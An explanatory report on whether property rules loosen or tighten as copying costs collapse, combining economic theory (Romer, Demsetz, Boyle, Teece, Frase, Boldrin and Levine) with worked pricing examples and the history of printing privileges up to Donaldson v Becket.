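# Do property rules loosen or tighten when goods become almost free to copy?

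## What does it mean for marginal cost to collapse, and for property rules to tighten?

An information good is a product whose value lies in its content rather than in the object that carries it, such as a novel, recording, film, computer program or trained AI model. The first copy takes a good deal of time or money to make, but anyone with the right equipment can then make more for much less. Since the 1990s that equipment has improved so much that one more copy of most such goods costs almost nothing. Economic theory gives more than one answer about whether prices then fall too, or whether owners find new ways to restrict use and charge for it. The debate is also confused because people use "property rules" to mean different things, including a statute, a contract, a lock on a file or the price a reader pays.

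### What a copy costs

A novelist may spend two years writing a book, and an editor and a designer may add some weeks of work. Economists call this the fixed cost, the cost of producing the first unit. It is the same whether the book sells ten copies or a million. The marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, here one more copy.

Anyone can look up the marginal cost of a printed novel. Amazon KDP's *Paperback Printing Cost* lists what Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), charges authors for printing. A black-ink paperback of ordinary size sold in the United States costs $1.00 plus $0.012 a page, so a 300-page novel costs $4.60 a copy. Amazon calls the $1.00 a "fixed cost", but the author pays it on every copy, so an economist would count it as part of the marginal cost. To cover the printing, Amazon also sets a minimum list price equal to the printing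 cost divided by the author's royalty rate. At a rate of 50 percent, the minimum for this novel is $9.20.

The same novel costs far less to send as a file. Amazon KDP's *eBook Royalties* gives an average delivery charge of $0.06 per e-book sold on the 70 percent royalty plan, about 1/77 of the printing bill. Amazon's own cost may well be lower than what it charges authors, but it cannot be exactly zero, because somebody still has to put the work in some physical form and distribute it, as the legal scholar Bracha points out in *Give Us Back Our Tragedy* (2018).

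Marginal cost collapses when it falls to a few cents or less while the fixed cost, such as the author's two years of work, stays about the same.

Price need not fall with marginal cost. Amazon KDP's *eBook List Price Requirements* gives the range of list prices that earn the 70 percent royalty on Amazon.com. Since July 7, 2026 the range has run from $2.99 to $12.99, and before that the ceiling had been $9.99 since 2007. The range doesn't show what authors actually charge, and an author who accepts a 35 percent royalty may go as low as $0.99. But even $2.99 is about fifty times the average delivery charge, so the cost of sending files is not what keeps e-book prices up.

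### Nonrival, and withheld all the same

Part of the reason to expect the price to fall is that ideas are nonrival, meaning one person can use them without leaving less for anyone else. Objects are rival, so if one driver burns a gallon of gasoline, nobody else can. Jones explains in *Paul Romer* (2019) that the economist put this distinction at the centre of his work on growth, for which he shared the 2018 Nobel prize. Jones gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a few cheap minerals and a little sugar dissolved in water, which saves children who would otherwise die of dehydration from diarrhoea. The packets of salts are rival, but any number of families can use the recipe.

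A novel is made up of an object, the paperback, which two people in different cities cannot read at once, and an idea in Romer's sense, the text. For most of the history of publishing, readers could get the text only by getting an object that contained it. The cost of the object was therefore much of what kept the text scarce, and distributing the text as a file removes most of that cost.

A good is excludable if its owner can withhold it from people who do not pay. This property is separate from rivalry, as two of Bracha's examples show. An open pasture is rival, since cows eat the grass, but without a fence nobody can keep other people's cows off it. A video clip behind a hypothetical cheap and unbreakable copy lock is nonrival and perfectly excludable. Excludability also depends on legal enforcement. The legal scholar Stern notes in *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry* (2024)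 that most valuable physical objects would be hard to protect by self-help alone but become highly excludable once courts and police back the owner.

Library e-books are an everyday example of a nonrival good that people have to queue for. One file could serve every reader in a town on the same evening. But OverDrive, which supplies e-books to libraries, lists "One Copy/One User" among its most common lending models. Under this model, only one reader at a time can borrow each copy the library buys. Toledo Library's *The Complex World of Library eBooks* explains that publishers set these terms. To shorten the wait for a popular title, the library has to buy more copies. *The Impact of E-Book Scarcity on Law School Instruction* (2026), on the RIPS Law Librarian Blog, describes students who assume that every treatise is instantly available online and find out otherwise the night before an exam.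 This scarcity comes from licence terms and digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks that limit how a person can open, copy or move a file.

### Why economists defend exclusive rights, and what the rights cost

The usual defence of such restrictions starts from the fixed cost, which the original author bears and a copier does not. Brent Lutes, chief economist of the U.S. Copyright Office, sets it out in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes 2025), a volume that gathers the views of outside economists and does not state the Office's own position. Both author and copier can reproduce the work for next to nothing. If nothing stops copiers from entering the market, they undercut the author until the price reaches their own marginal cost, which for a digital work is effectively zero. An author who foresees this may not expect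 to recover the two years of work, and so may never do it. Copyright keeps copiers out for a time, so the author can charge more than the marginal cost and use the difference to pay for the first copy. Lutes notes in passing that how much protection an author needs depends on how fast the copiers arrive. This matters a good deal when a technology shortens the delay.

Romer reached a similar conclusion without mentioning copiers. Let *A* stand for the stock of ideas, *X* for all the rival inputs (workers, machines, ingredients) and *Y* for output, so that *Y* = *F*(*A*, *X*). A second laboratory identical to the first will make the same antibiotic at the same rate from the same recipe, so doubling *X* alone doubles *Y*. In general, *F*(*A*, λ*X*) = λ*Y* for any λ greater than one. Suppose that firms in a perfectly competitive market pay each worker and machine its marginal product, the extra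 output it brings. Because output scales in this way, Euler's theorem implies that those payments use up all of *Y*, leaving nothing for whoever found the recipe. For the finder to earn anything, some rival input must be paid less than its marginal product, which happens in Romer's model because firms have some power over price. The result holds even if competitors are honest, but it doesn't settle which institution should reward the finder.

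Exclusive rights hurt people who would have bought at a lower price. Economists use the term deadweight loss for the value lost when people who would pay more than the marginal cost, but less than the price, go without. For example, a reader who would pay $2 for a $9.99 file doesn't get it, though sending it costs only six cents. Macaulay told the House of Commons in 1841 that copyright was "a tax on readers for the purpose of giving a bounty to writers", and said he would submit to it for the sake of the bounty. In *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* (1989), Landes, an economist, and Posner, a federal judge, described balancing access and incentives as the central problem of copyright law. Lutes adds that exclusive rights can also hurt authors. New works draw on old ones, so high prices for existing works make new ones more expensive to create, and rights stronger than an author needs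 to recover the fixed cost can reduce creation as well as reading.

Bracha is more critical of this bargain. He argues that once a novel exists, excluding readers from it does no good, and the only justification for exclusion is that the prospect of it encouraged someone to write. Governments can also encourage writing through prizes, subsidies or direct production, none of which requires excluding readers. He grants that each of these has drawbacks and that property may still be the better choice in a given case. But he wants the options compared, which defenders of copyright have often failed to do because they asked only whether some protection is better than none.

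Publishers say that someone has to pay for access. In September 2026 the Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild released a study by economists at the consultancy Secretariat Advisors, who report harm to commercial book sales in every format as public libraries favour e-books (announced in the association's *New Study Analyzes the Impact of Library E-Lending on Commercial Book Markets*, 2026). The association and the guild represent people who earn their living from book sales, which is a reason for caution about the size of the harm. But the mechanism is plausible, since borrowing a book for free on a phone is a closer substitute for buying it than borrowing it in person at a library.

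### Is information really nonrival?

Stern thinks the whole discussion rests on too narrow an idea of rivalry. In 2015 lawyers for the singer Steven Tyler demanded that Donald Trump stop playing "Dream On" at campaign rallies. Tyler objected to that use of the song, much as a conservationist wants a meadow left alone without wishing to build on it. Their wishes conflicted, even though the song was not rival on the textbook definition, since the rallies left everyone else as able to hear it as before. Stern proposes calling a good rival to the extent that people's wishes about its use are incompatible. On that definition, songs, secrets and private facts can be as rival as land. If acting against such wishes counts as a harm, the full social cost of one more use may be well above zero.

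His second complaint is that marginal cost itself "verges on a category mistake" when people consume a good jointly. The useful question about apples is how many to grow, but for a novel or a fireworks display it is whether to make it at all, which depends on its total value to everybody. In Stern's example, a display costs $21 and is worth $15, $10 and $5 to three neighbours. It should go ahead because its total value is $30. Yet no single ticket price covers the cost, since a $5 ticket raises $15, a $10 ticket raises $20, and a $15 ticket raises only $15. A perfect fence around the field would not help, because the organiser would still have to find out what each neighbour would pay, and the neighbours have reason to understate it. So sellers sometimes cannot recover the cost of the first copy even when they can exclude everyone who doesn't pay.

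Six years earlier, Bracha had defended nonrivalry against a related objection, that heavy use wears out a cultural work by overexposing it or muddying its meaning. He accepts that rivalry is a matter of degree, but he compares most of these harms to the harm one person does to another by breathing, which is real in principle but far too small to justify a system of control. He also doubts that muddied meaning is a harm at all, since few people would say the countless versions of *Romeo and Juliet* have left us worse off.

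This answers the argument from overexposure well but answers Stern only in part, because the conflicts he describes do not depend on wear. He does, however, expressly set aside preferences that are purely about money, so a publisher's limit on library loans to protect sales does not count as rivalry even by his definition. Most disputes over cheap copies are of that sort. His objection applies where the use itself does the injury, as with private data or a reputation. For ordinary priced copies the textbook account holds, provided that "marginal cost" means only the cost of making and delivering one more copy.

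### Five measures of a property regime

A property regime is the set of laws, contracts, technical controls and enforcement that determines who may use a good and on what terms. A regime can tighten in several ways, and an observer can check each one separately.

| Measure | What to look at | Signs of tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and length of legal rights | Which acts need the owner's permission, and for how many years | More acts, more years |
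| Contract terms | What buyers and licensees must agree to | Expiry dates, caps on use, bans on lending or resale |
| Technical controls | What the file, device or service allows a user to do | Locks, compulsory accounts, limits on simultaneous users |
| Enforcement | How often owners and governments act against breaches, and with what penalties | More lawsuits, removals and fines |
| Access and price | How many people can in practice use the good, and what they pay | Fewer users, higher prices |

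The first four are means of control and the fifth is the result. Each case in the later sections, from printed books to AI models, gets a score on all five. A single verdict would hide too much, because different people determine each one: legislators write statutes, companies write licences, engineers build locks, and readers decide how much to obey. Lutes says that new technology changes how much market power existing laws confer. A statute can come to protect an owner much less, or much more, without any change in its wording.

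Publishers have tightened the rules on library books by contract, without new legislation. A library that buys a hardback owns it and can lend it for years. Many e-book licences are now "metered", meaning that the title disappears from the collection after a set period or number of loans. In 2018 the most common metered terms were 26 checkouts or two years, according to Information Today, a publisher for the library trade, which reports that the five largest publishers have all since moved to metered licences only. The same report says that libraries can now choose among more kinds of metered licence, some of them good for 100 loans. E-books also give access to remote students who could never have reached the hardback, but only until the licence runs out.

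The early Web is the clearest case of the law tightening while access widens. The National Research Council's *Copyright in the Digital Era* (2013) dates the change to the rollout of the Web in the 1990s, when people became able to distribute digital content instantly and widely at little or no extra cost. Forwarding a file makes a copy, and copyright covers copying, so acts once too small or too private to draw legal attention now fell within the law. Newman (2013), in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, quotes a complaint from 2004 that the law had for the first time come to cover the ordinary ways in which people create and share culture. He also quotes the law professor Greg Lastowka, who observed in 2007 that the price of "open copyright" material, the work that amateurs put online for anyone to use, was heading towards zero. So the regime had tightened on the first measure, but on the fifth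 it had loosened for a large and growing body of work. Lastowka's remark covered only work that its makers chose to give away, so it is not evidence about the price of a bestseller.

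## What does economic theory predict?

Suppose only one publisher may sell a certain novel. Twenty people might want it, and the most each would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $20, so at a price of *P* dollars the publisher sells *Q* = 20 − *P* copies. If a copy costs $10 to print, the publisher's profit is (*P* − 10)(20 − *P*). That is $24 at a price of $14, $25 at $15 and $24 at $16, so the publisher charges $15 and sells five copies. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the copies are worth to the buyers and what they pay, is $12.50. Five more people would have paid more than the printing cost but less than $15, so the deadweight loss, the value lost because they don't get copies, is also $12.50.

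Now let the publisher sell files that cost nothing to copy. The best price drops to $10, and ten people buy.

| | One seller, copies cost $10 | One seller, copies cost nothing | Anyone may copy, copies cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $15 | $10 | $0 |
| Readers | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Publisher's profit | $25 | $100 | $0 |
| Consumer surplus | $12.50 | $50 | $200 |
| Deadweight loss | $12.50 | $50 | $0 |

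When the cost of printing a copy falls from $10 to zero, twice as many people read the novel and each pays a third less. Yet the right to exclude becomes worth four times as much to the publisher, who would earn nothing if rivals could sell the same text at cost. Readers also have more to gain from ending exclusion, because their total loss from it rises from $37.50 to $150.

The fourfold rise depends on the numbers in the example. If the most anyone would pay is *a* and a copy costs *c*, the best price is (*a* + *c*)/2 and the profit is (*a* − *c*)²/4. Amazon charges $4.60 to print a paperback and six cents to deliver a file. If *a* is $20, moving from paperback to file lowers the best price from $12.30 to $10.03 and raises the profit from about $59 to $99, or by two-thirds. With this demand curve, a single seller passes on only half of any saving to buyers.

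The $200 in the last column also assumes that the novel exists. If writing it costs $60, a publisher with exclusive rights would turn it down when copies cost $10 and accept it when they cost nothing. Economists dispute whether anyone would write it under free copying.

### Prices follow costs down

Jeremy Rifkin, who writes on technology and the economy, expects most of the economy to move towards the last column. In *The End of the Capitalist Era, and What Comes Next* (2014), he argues that competition pushes firms to raise productivity and cut marginal costs until goods are nearly free and no longer "subject to market forces". People then make things for one another on what he calls the Collaborative Commons, which he thinks will be the main way of organising economic life in most of the world by 2050. He answers the objection that nobody would invent anything without a way to recover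 the cost by saying that millions of people already make software, videos and courses without one. He also says that access is becoming more important than ownership.

Rifkin calls the signs of this change "soft and largely anecdotal". His mechanism also requires that rivals be allowed to sell the same good, which copyright forbids. Most of his examples, such as free online courses and home videos, are goods whose makers chose not to exclude anyone. But free goods can still reduce the value of someone else's copyright. If good free novels cut what each reader would pay for the publisher's novel to a quarter of what it was, the most profitable price falls to $2.50 and the profit to $25, even though the copyright is as strong as before.

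Michele Boldrin and David Levine's *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2002) uses a formal model to dispute that cheap copying makes exclusive rights necessary. In it, they argue that an idea has economic value only when a person, a machine or a copy embodies it, and that making another copy always takes time. In the model, a book's author can sell the first copy but cannot stop the buyer from copying it. Whoever holds a copy can either read it now or use it to make β copies for the next period. The price of the first copy, *q*₀, therefore equals the present value of all the use that people will get from it and the copies descended from it. The author writes the book if the cost of writing it is no more than *q*₀.

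Faster copying can raise *q*₀, the price of the first copy. When later copies will be plentiful, people who are willing to wait set aside early ones for copying, which makes reading today scarcer and more expensive. The result depends on how willing readers are to shift reading from one period to another. In the model, satisfaction from consuming *c* copies is −*c*^(−θ)/θ, where a lower θ means more willingness to shift. If people value a reading next period half as much as one today, and reading uses up the copy, *q*₀ changes as follows.

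| Copies made from each copy per period (β) | Readers willing to wait (θ = −0.5) | Readers unwilling to wait (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| 3.9 | 6.32 | 2.43 |

In the right-hand column, the price keeps falling as copying speeds up but never drops below 1, because only one copy exists in the first period and impatient readers will pay for it. Boldrin and Levine point to films that cover their costs in first-run cinemas and books that do so in hardcover. They also point to financial securities, where firms that invent a new product keep a large share of the market even though rivals copy it very quickly.

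Boldrin and Levine's model depends heavily on the assumption that everyone who wants a copy has to buy it from someone who has one, which lets the author collect in advance for all later copying. If readers give files to friends for free, a buyer cannot resell them and won't pay for the right to do so. The model therefore removes the author's control over other people's copies but keeps every holder's control over their own. Boldrin and Levine accept that the first sale may not cover the cost of a work that would have been worth making, but add that a monopoly holder has reason to suppress later inventions that would displace the old one. Their paper, *Perfectly competitive innovation*, won wide attention and "caught serious flak", according to Reason's *Creation Myths* (2003). In their later journal article of the same title, they write that little is known about the source and size of these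 competitive earnings, which fairly describes the evidence for the model.

### Property where it pays

The economist Harold Demsetz's theory points the other way. His *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967) starts from externalities, by which he means effects on other people that someone ignores because bringing them into the decision would cost too much. A hunter who takes too many beavers leaves fewer for everyone else, and has no reason to care. Property can fix this by making the cost fall on the owner, but setting up and policing property is itself costly. Demsetz argues that new property rights emerge when their gains come to exceed that cost, usually because technology or prices have changed.

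His main case is the fur trade among the Montagnais, an Indigenous people of the region around Quebec, and draws on research by the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock. A Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them recorded nothing like private land. People hunted for food and a few furs, and overhunting did little harm. European traders then made furs far more valuable, and hunting increased. By the early eighteenth century, groups were dividing up hunting grounds for a season, and a writer in 1723 described hunters marking their territory by cutting their crests into trees. By the middle of the century, the territories were fairly stable. The rules were strictest about the parts of an animal that could be sold, so a starving man could kill and eat another's beaver as long as he left the fur and the tail.

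Private hunting grounds did not develop on the plains of the Southwest. Before Europeans brought cattle, no animal there had the commercial value of a beaver. Grazing animals also wander over much larger areas than forest animals, so a private hunting ground on the plains would have taken more work to maintain and yielded less. The comparison is suggestive, but Demsetz says that a rigorous test would take much more empirical work.

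The same reasoning applies to the novel. Suppose the publisher must spend $40 on lawyers and locks to keep copiers out. When copies cost $10, the right earns the publisher $25, which is less than the cost of enforcing it, so the publisher doesn't. When copies cost nothing, the right earns $100, and the publisher enforces it. Cheaper copying therefore leads to stricter enforcement of property rules, with no change in the law.

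Cheaper fencing can also tighten property rules. Farmers on the American plains had little timber for fences, but after barbed wire went on sale in the 1870s, they could afford to keep other people's cattle off their crops. *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights*, an essay published by Econlib, restates Demsetz's argument as a theory of how people respond when the cost of dealing with an externality changes. In *Fencing off ideas* (2002), the legal scholar James Boyle called technical locks on files "digital barbed wire". But a technology that makes copying cheap may also make copiers harder to catch. If the cost of enforcement rises from $40 to $120, the publisher gives up, even though the right has become more valuable. So the theory gives no firm prediction about cheap copies until someone has measured both the gain from enforcing the right and the cost.

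Demsetz accepted the usual defence of copyright and patents, and called the relevant variables "identical" to those for land. He equated them too quickly, because a novel is non-rival: unlike the beavers in his land example, one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Exclusion can still help fund the next novel. But if excluding people from an existing novel earns the publisher $100 and costs readers $150, the publisher compares only the $100 with the cost of enforcement. Property rights may therefore appear even where the total losses exceed the owner's gain.

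### Owners who ask for more

Demsetz said little about who changes the rules. He thought that in Western societies they changed mostly through custom and the gradual work of the courts. Copyright changes largely by statute, so lobbying can shape it. In the example, the publisher has $100 at stake and no reader stands to lose more than $10, so the publisher has a reason to hire a lobbyist and the readers do not, though together they lose more. According to Boyle's *The Public Domain* (2008), the US Congress has told the affected industries to draft an agreement among themselves in the form of a law, without the public taking part, and bring it back for enactment. He thinks this did less harm when copying took a printing press and copyright mostly governed competitors.

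The owners' case assumes that the law must get stronger as copying gets cheaper, and that owners need perfect control when copying costs nothing. Boyle illustrates this assumption with a line that runs from a monk copying Aristotle by hand, through the printing press and the photocopier, to the Internet. In this account, the monk needs no copyright because whoever holds the manuscript controls it. The press led to the Statute of Anne, the English copyright act of 1710, and the Internet led to a group of American laws that includes the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

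Boyle replies that the Internet also cuts what owners spend on production, distribution and advertising, and greatly enlarges their market. Search engines help them find illicit copies. A large market with a lot of illicit copying may bring in more than a small one under tight control. In the example of the novel, if three-quarters of readers at every level of income and interest take a free copy, the publisher sells to the rest at $10 and earns $25, as much as when each copy cost $10 to print and nobody took a free one. The novel costs the same to write as before, so the publisher needs no stronger rights to be as well off. In practice, more readers could take free copies, or the keenest buyers could be the first to take them. Boyle admits that nobody had the evidence to say whether the Internet had left owners better or worse off. His own view that it had helped them was an intuition based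 partly on the video recorder. He concludes that people who want stronger rights should have to show the need for them.

He also thinks that each new right leads to demands for others. To sell to every reader without giving up revenue, an owner has to charge each one the most they would pay. For the novel, this would mean 20 readers, a profit of $200 and no deadweight loss, but also no consumer surplus. The publisher would have to know what each reader would pay and stop those who pay little from reselling to those who would pay more. So owners ask for weaker privacy rules, enforceable click-through contracts, looser antitrust law, and legal backing for files that open on only one machine. In the example, they would be competing for another $100, as much as the original right was worth.

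Boyle calls all this a second enclosure movement, after the English landlords who turned common land into private property between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. In both cases the state created new rights over things that people had used freely or that had been outside the market, which in the second case include facts in databases and the sequences of human genes. Defenders of both said that private property would raise output and save lives. Economic historians long held that enclosure in England had done so, because a single owner would drain the land, rotate the crops and prevent overgrazing. Some recent research, which Boyle mentions without taking sides, casts doubt on the gain in output.

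The comparison fails where land and information differ, and Boyle's argument relies on those differences. Land is rival, so a fence can save a common pasture from too many cows, but a text is not worn out by use. An information commons may instead have too few people willing to add to it, and property rights over existing works help with that only to the extent that they fund new ones. Those rights can also hinder new work. A researcher who needs permission from a dozen owners may drop the project, a problem that the legal scholars Heller and Eisenberg named the "tragedy of the anticommons". English commoners also lost land they had lived off, whereas much of what Boyle calls enclosure covers material that nobody had used before, such as newly read gene sequences. He favours intellectual property in moderation and warns against overstating the harm. His enclosure story is therefore more useful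 for explaining how rights grow than for measuring the damage.

### Profit moves to what stays scarce

A publisher who loses control of a text may not be the one who profits from it anyway. In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece (1986) asked why firms that invent something so often earn little from it. He wrote that when imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of "certain complementary assets", such as factories, repair services or shops, that the invention needs to reach its users. In this report, such an asset is called a scarce complement, meaning something that is needed to use a cheap good but remains hard to obtain.

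Much depends on appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep, which William Nordhaus estimates at a few percent on average. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his earlier article, Teece calls a regime tight when the technology is fairly easy to protect, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and loose when protection is almost impossible, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints. Tight regimes are the exception, but an innovator in a loose one can still do well if the complements, the other things needed to make and sell the product, are ordinary and available from many firms, like the machinery for making running shoes. If one firm owns an essential specialised complement, it could in principle take all the profit.

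Teece's leading example is the CAT scanner, invented by an engineer at the British firm EMI. EMI brought it to the United States in 1973, lost the lead there within six years and left the business within eight. The machine was so complicated that hospitals needed training and servicing. EMI was poor at both, while General Electric and a smaller rival, Technicare, already had the staff and the reputation, and could take EMI's design apart and copy it. In 1979 the inventor shared a Nobel prize, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover. The case is complicated by an American rule that began in 1977 and required approval for such purchases, which shrank the market. But the rule applied to EMI's rivals too, so it does not explain why they overtook EMI.

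The publisher's $100 can move to another company in the same way. Suppose anyone may copy the novel, but people can read it only on one company's device, which costs nothing to make. The device maker then faces the same demand the publisher did, so it charges $10 and earns $100, and readers gain nothing from free copying. Readers are worse off if the publisher and the device maker can both exclude them and set their prices separately. Each then charges $6.67, the reader pays $13.33, and fewer than seven people read the book. The two firms together earn about $89, less than either would have earned alone, because each ignores the sales that its price takes from the other.

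The scarce complement to an information good is often less tangible than a factory, such as attention or access to distribution. In *Information Rules* (1999), the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian took up Herbert Simon's remark that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. When attention is scarce, whoever directs readers to one book among millions can charge for doing so. Teece quotes someone in the computer industry of the 1980s complaining that small firms could not get their products onto dealers' shelves: "The point of distribution is where the profit and the power are".

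### Abundant goods and owned designs

The left-wing writer Peter Frase describes an extreme case of tighter property rules in *Anti-Star Trek* (2010). He imagines a society with free energy and the replicator from the television series, a machine that copies any object without labour. In the series, the result is a society without money. Frase asks how a society with the same machines could keep profit and class power, and answers that it could do so through intellectual property. People could own a replicator only under licence, and would pay the owner of the pattern for tea each time they made a cup. He takes from Boldrin and Levine the observation that a coffee seller can decide whether to sell you a cup but not how you drink it, while the owner of an idea can control what you do with your own copy.

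In *Four Futures* (2011), Frase gave the name "rentism" to an order whose owners live on rent, meaning income above what was needed to create a good. Rentism needs the state to extend intellectual property, as capitalism once needed the state to enclose common land. Frase draws this parallel in *We Have Always Been Rentiers* (2013). Boyle describes a drift in the law that he thinks better evidence could halt, whereas Frase thinks the owners depend on legally created scarcity for their income.

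Frase thinks that such a society would be unstable, because people need an income to pay the fees and machines have taken over production. Some people would still design things, sue one another, advertise, or do what the economists Bowles and Jayadev call guard labour, the work of monitoring people and protecting property. He doubts that these jobs would employ enough people, and expects automation to reach them too. If everyone could pay only half as much for the novel, the publisher's profit would fall from $100 to $50, however strict the copyright. The owners as a group would gain from taxes that returned money to readers, but each would prefer that the others paid. This thought experiment assumes that the state can stop people from sharing patterns, which is in doubt. It also leaves out services. A reader of Frase's post recalled a 1945 story by George O. Smith in which a replicator makes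 material goods worthless, but someone with appendicitis still has to find a doctor.

### What each prediction implies

Several of these predictions can be right at once, since statutes may tighten while prices fall and the profits go to a device maker. Demsetz and Boyle would both expect new locks on files, so evidence about timing and coverage is more useful for telling the accounts apart. If owners pursue copiers only where enforcement is profitable, that favours Demsetz. Longer copyright for novels whose authors are already dead favours the lobbying account, since it cannot lead those authors to write more.

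| Prediction | What we should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices fall to marginal cost (Rifkin; Boldrin and Levine) | Prices of single works drift towards a few cents, and new works keep appearing where copying is free | Prices hold up after delivery costs vanish, or new work dries up |
| Property tightens where it pays (Demsetz) | Owners enforce most where copies are valuable and fences cheap, and give up where enforcement costs more than it earns | Enforcement bears no relation to what it costs or brings in |
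| Owners win stronger rights (Boyle) | Legislatures extend rights after each new copying technology, including for works already made and for owners whose incomes are rising | Legislatures often refuse, or cut rights back |
| Profit moves to a scarce complement (Teece) | Copies get cheaper while firms that control distribution, devices or attention earn more | Creators with no such control keep most of the income |
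| Designs stay scarce while goods become abundant (Frase) | Licence fees and spending on enforcement take a growing share of income, and buyers struggle to pay | Fees fall with costs, or wages keep up with them |

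## What happened when printing and recording first made copies cheap?

Copying became much cheaper at least twice before computers. Printers replaced scribes in the fifteenth century, and machines began to reproduce music and then television in the twentieth. Extra copies were never free, because a book took paper and labour and a recording took a disc or a tape. But they were cheap enough, compared with the first copy, to start a long dispute about who was allowed to make them.

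### What the press did to the price of a book

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first printing press with movable type in Mainz between 1446 and 1450. Book prices fell by two-thirds over the next half-century, according to the economist Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). In LSE Business Review, Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold put the fall at 2.4 percent a year for more than a century, or 1.7 percent after allowing for changes in content, format and illustration. At those rates, prices fall by 91 or 82 percent in a hundred years. Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019) gives the same data in terms of wages, with the price of 200 pages falling from weeks of pay to much less than a day's.

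Competition caused part of this. Guild rules did not cover printing, and Dittmar and Seabold find that when one more firm began printing in a city, book prices there fell by 25 percent. Printers may have chosen cities where cheap books were about to sell well, so competition may not explain the whole drop. Distance protected local sellers from competition. Dittmar cites contracts from the late 1500s in which carrying books about 360 km added 20 percent to their price. A printer with no rival nearby could therefore charge more, even without a legal right to exclude competitors.

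Printing also changed which books people could read. In *The Political Economy of Reading*, a 2005 lecture, the historian William St Clair found that print runs in Europe and North America stayed between about 500 and 3,000 copies until the nineteenth century. If setting the type costs as much as printing 1,000 copies, the average cost per copy is three times the cost of printing alone in a run of 500, 1.33 times in a run of 3,000, and 1.17 times in a run of 6,000. Beyond 3,000, a printer saves little and risks being left with unsold copies. St Clair concludes that it was more profitable to reuse the type for another book, so movable type encouraged new writing more than further copies of old books.

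### Privileges and the Stationers' Company

Unlike scribes, printers had to buy equipment and pay for typesetting before they sold anything, and they soon asked rulers to keep competitors away. In an early case, the German printer Johannes of Speyer obtained a five-year exclusive privilege in Venice in 1469 (*Privilege and Property*, Open Book Publishers, 2010). The privilege lapsed when he died the following year, and Venice went on to become Europe's leading printing centre.

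In England the privilege went to a whole trade. The Crown incorporated the Stationers' Company, a guild of London printers and booksellers, in 1557. In 1583 a report to the Privy Council recommended giving the first printer of a text the exclusive right to it, according to the London Review of Books' review of St Clair's *The Reading Nation in the Romantic Period*. The Licensing Act of 1662 gave the company the exclusive power to print and the job of censoring, as COVE's *The Statute of Anne* explains. This let the booksellers keep prices high and the government keep dangerous books away from people who were not rich.

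Printing had made copies cheaper, but booksellers, who treated their rights as permanent, came to withhold the cheapest kind. Until the 1620s, several printers owned the rights to different Shakespeare plays and sold them cheaply one at a time. The publishers of the First Folio bought up most of those rights, and from 1623 nearly all the plays were available only in one large, expensive volume. St Clair also found that in about 1600 the English trade suddenly stopped making abridgements and anthologies from texts under copyright. He thinks publishers wanted to protect the price of the full versions.

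This history only partly fits Demsetz's theory that property appears when it becomes worth enforcing. China had movable type and a flourishing book trade by the eleventh century, yet its authors had no property right in their words, according to an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. In Europe, cheap copying gave printers a reason to want exclusive rights, and they got them because governments had their own reasons to grant them.

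### The Statute of Anne

When the Licensing Act lapsed in 1695, the Stationers lost its protection and other printers began reprinting their books. In December 1709 a group of leading stationers petitioned the House of Commons, complaining that the reprinters were ruining them and discouraging authors.

According to the legal historian Ronan Deazley's *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (2008), the bill that followed treated a text as property like any other and set no time limit. Parliament changed it from an act for "Securing the Property of Copies in Books" to one for "the Encouragement of Learning" and removed the reference to authors' "undoubted Property". The final version, the world's first copyright statute, gave new books 14 years of protection, with another 14 if the author was still alive. Books already in print got a single term of 21 years. Anyone could now own a copyright,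 not only members of the company.

Parliament also tried to control book prices directly. A clause transcribed in The History of Copyright's *The Statute of Anne, 1710* let the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Lord Chancellor and other officials investigate a price that was "too High or Unreasonable" and set a lower one. Parliament repealed the clause in 1739.

Historians disagree about whom the Act favoured. The book historian John Feather sees it as a way of keeping a few London firms in control. Deazley replies that the price clause, the open market in copyrights and the freedom to import books in foreign languages all worked against those firms. Deazley's view fits the text of the statute better, but Feather's is closer to what happened over the next sixty years, because the courts did not apply the time limit.

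### Donaldson v Becket

The 1710 Act's protection for old books ran out in 1731, but London booksellers kept obtaining injunctions from the Court of Chancery against people who reprinted those books. The booksellers argued that authors had a permanent right at common law, the law judges develop through their decisions, and had sold that right to them. In their view, the Act only added remedies for a limited time. In 1769 the Court of King's Bench accepted this argument in *Millar v Taylor*, a case about James Thomson's poem *The Seasons*. Thomson had been dead for 21 years, so the money at stake would go to booksellers.

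Scottish judges disagreed, and in 1773 Scotland's Court of Session rejected copyright at common law (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on Hinton v. Donaldson (1773)*). Alexander Donaldson, the Edinburgh bookseller in that case, had already opened a shop in London, where he sold books at about half the usual price after their statutory copyright had expired. Thomas Becket obtained an injunction to stop him printing *The Seasons*, and Donaldson appealed to the House of Lords.

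Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)*, shows that six of the eleven common-law judges who advised the Lords thought the common-law right had survived the 1710 Act. The usual account has six of them saying the Act ended the right, because of a reporting error about one judge. Lord Camden warned that booksellers with a permanent right would charge whatever "their avarice chuses to demand", and said that knowledge and science were not "to be bound in such cobweb chains". The Lords rejected the majority's view and lifted the injunction, which ended the claim to perpetual copyright in published books.

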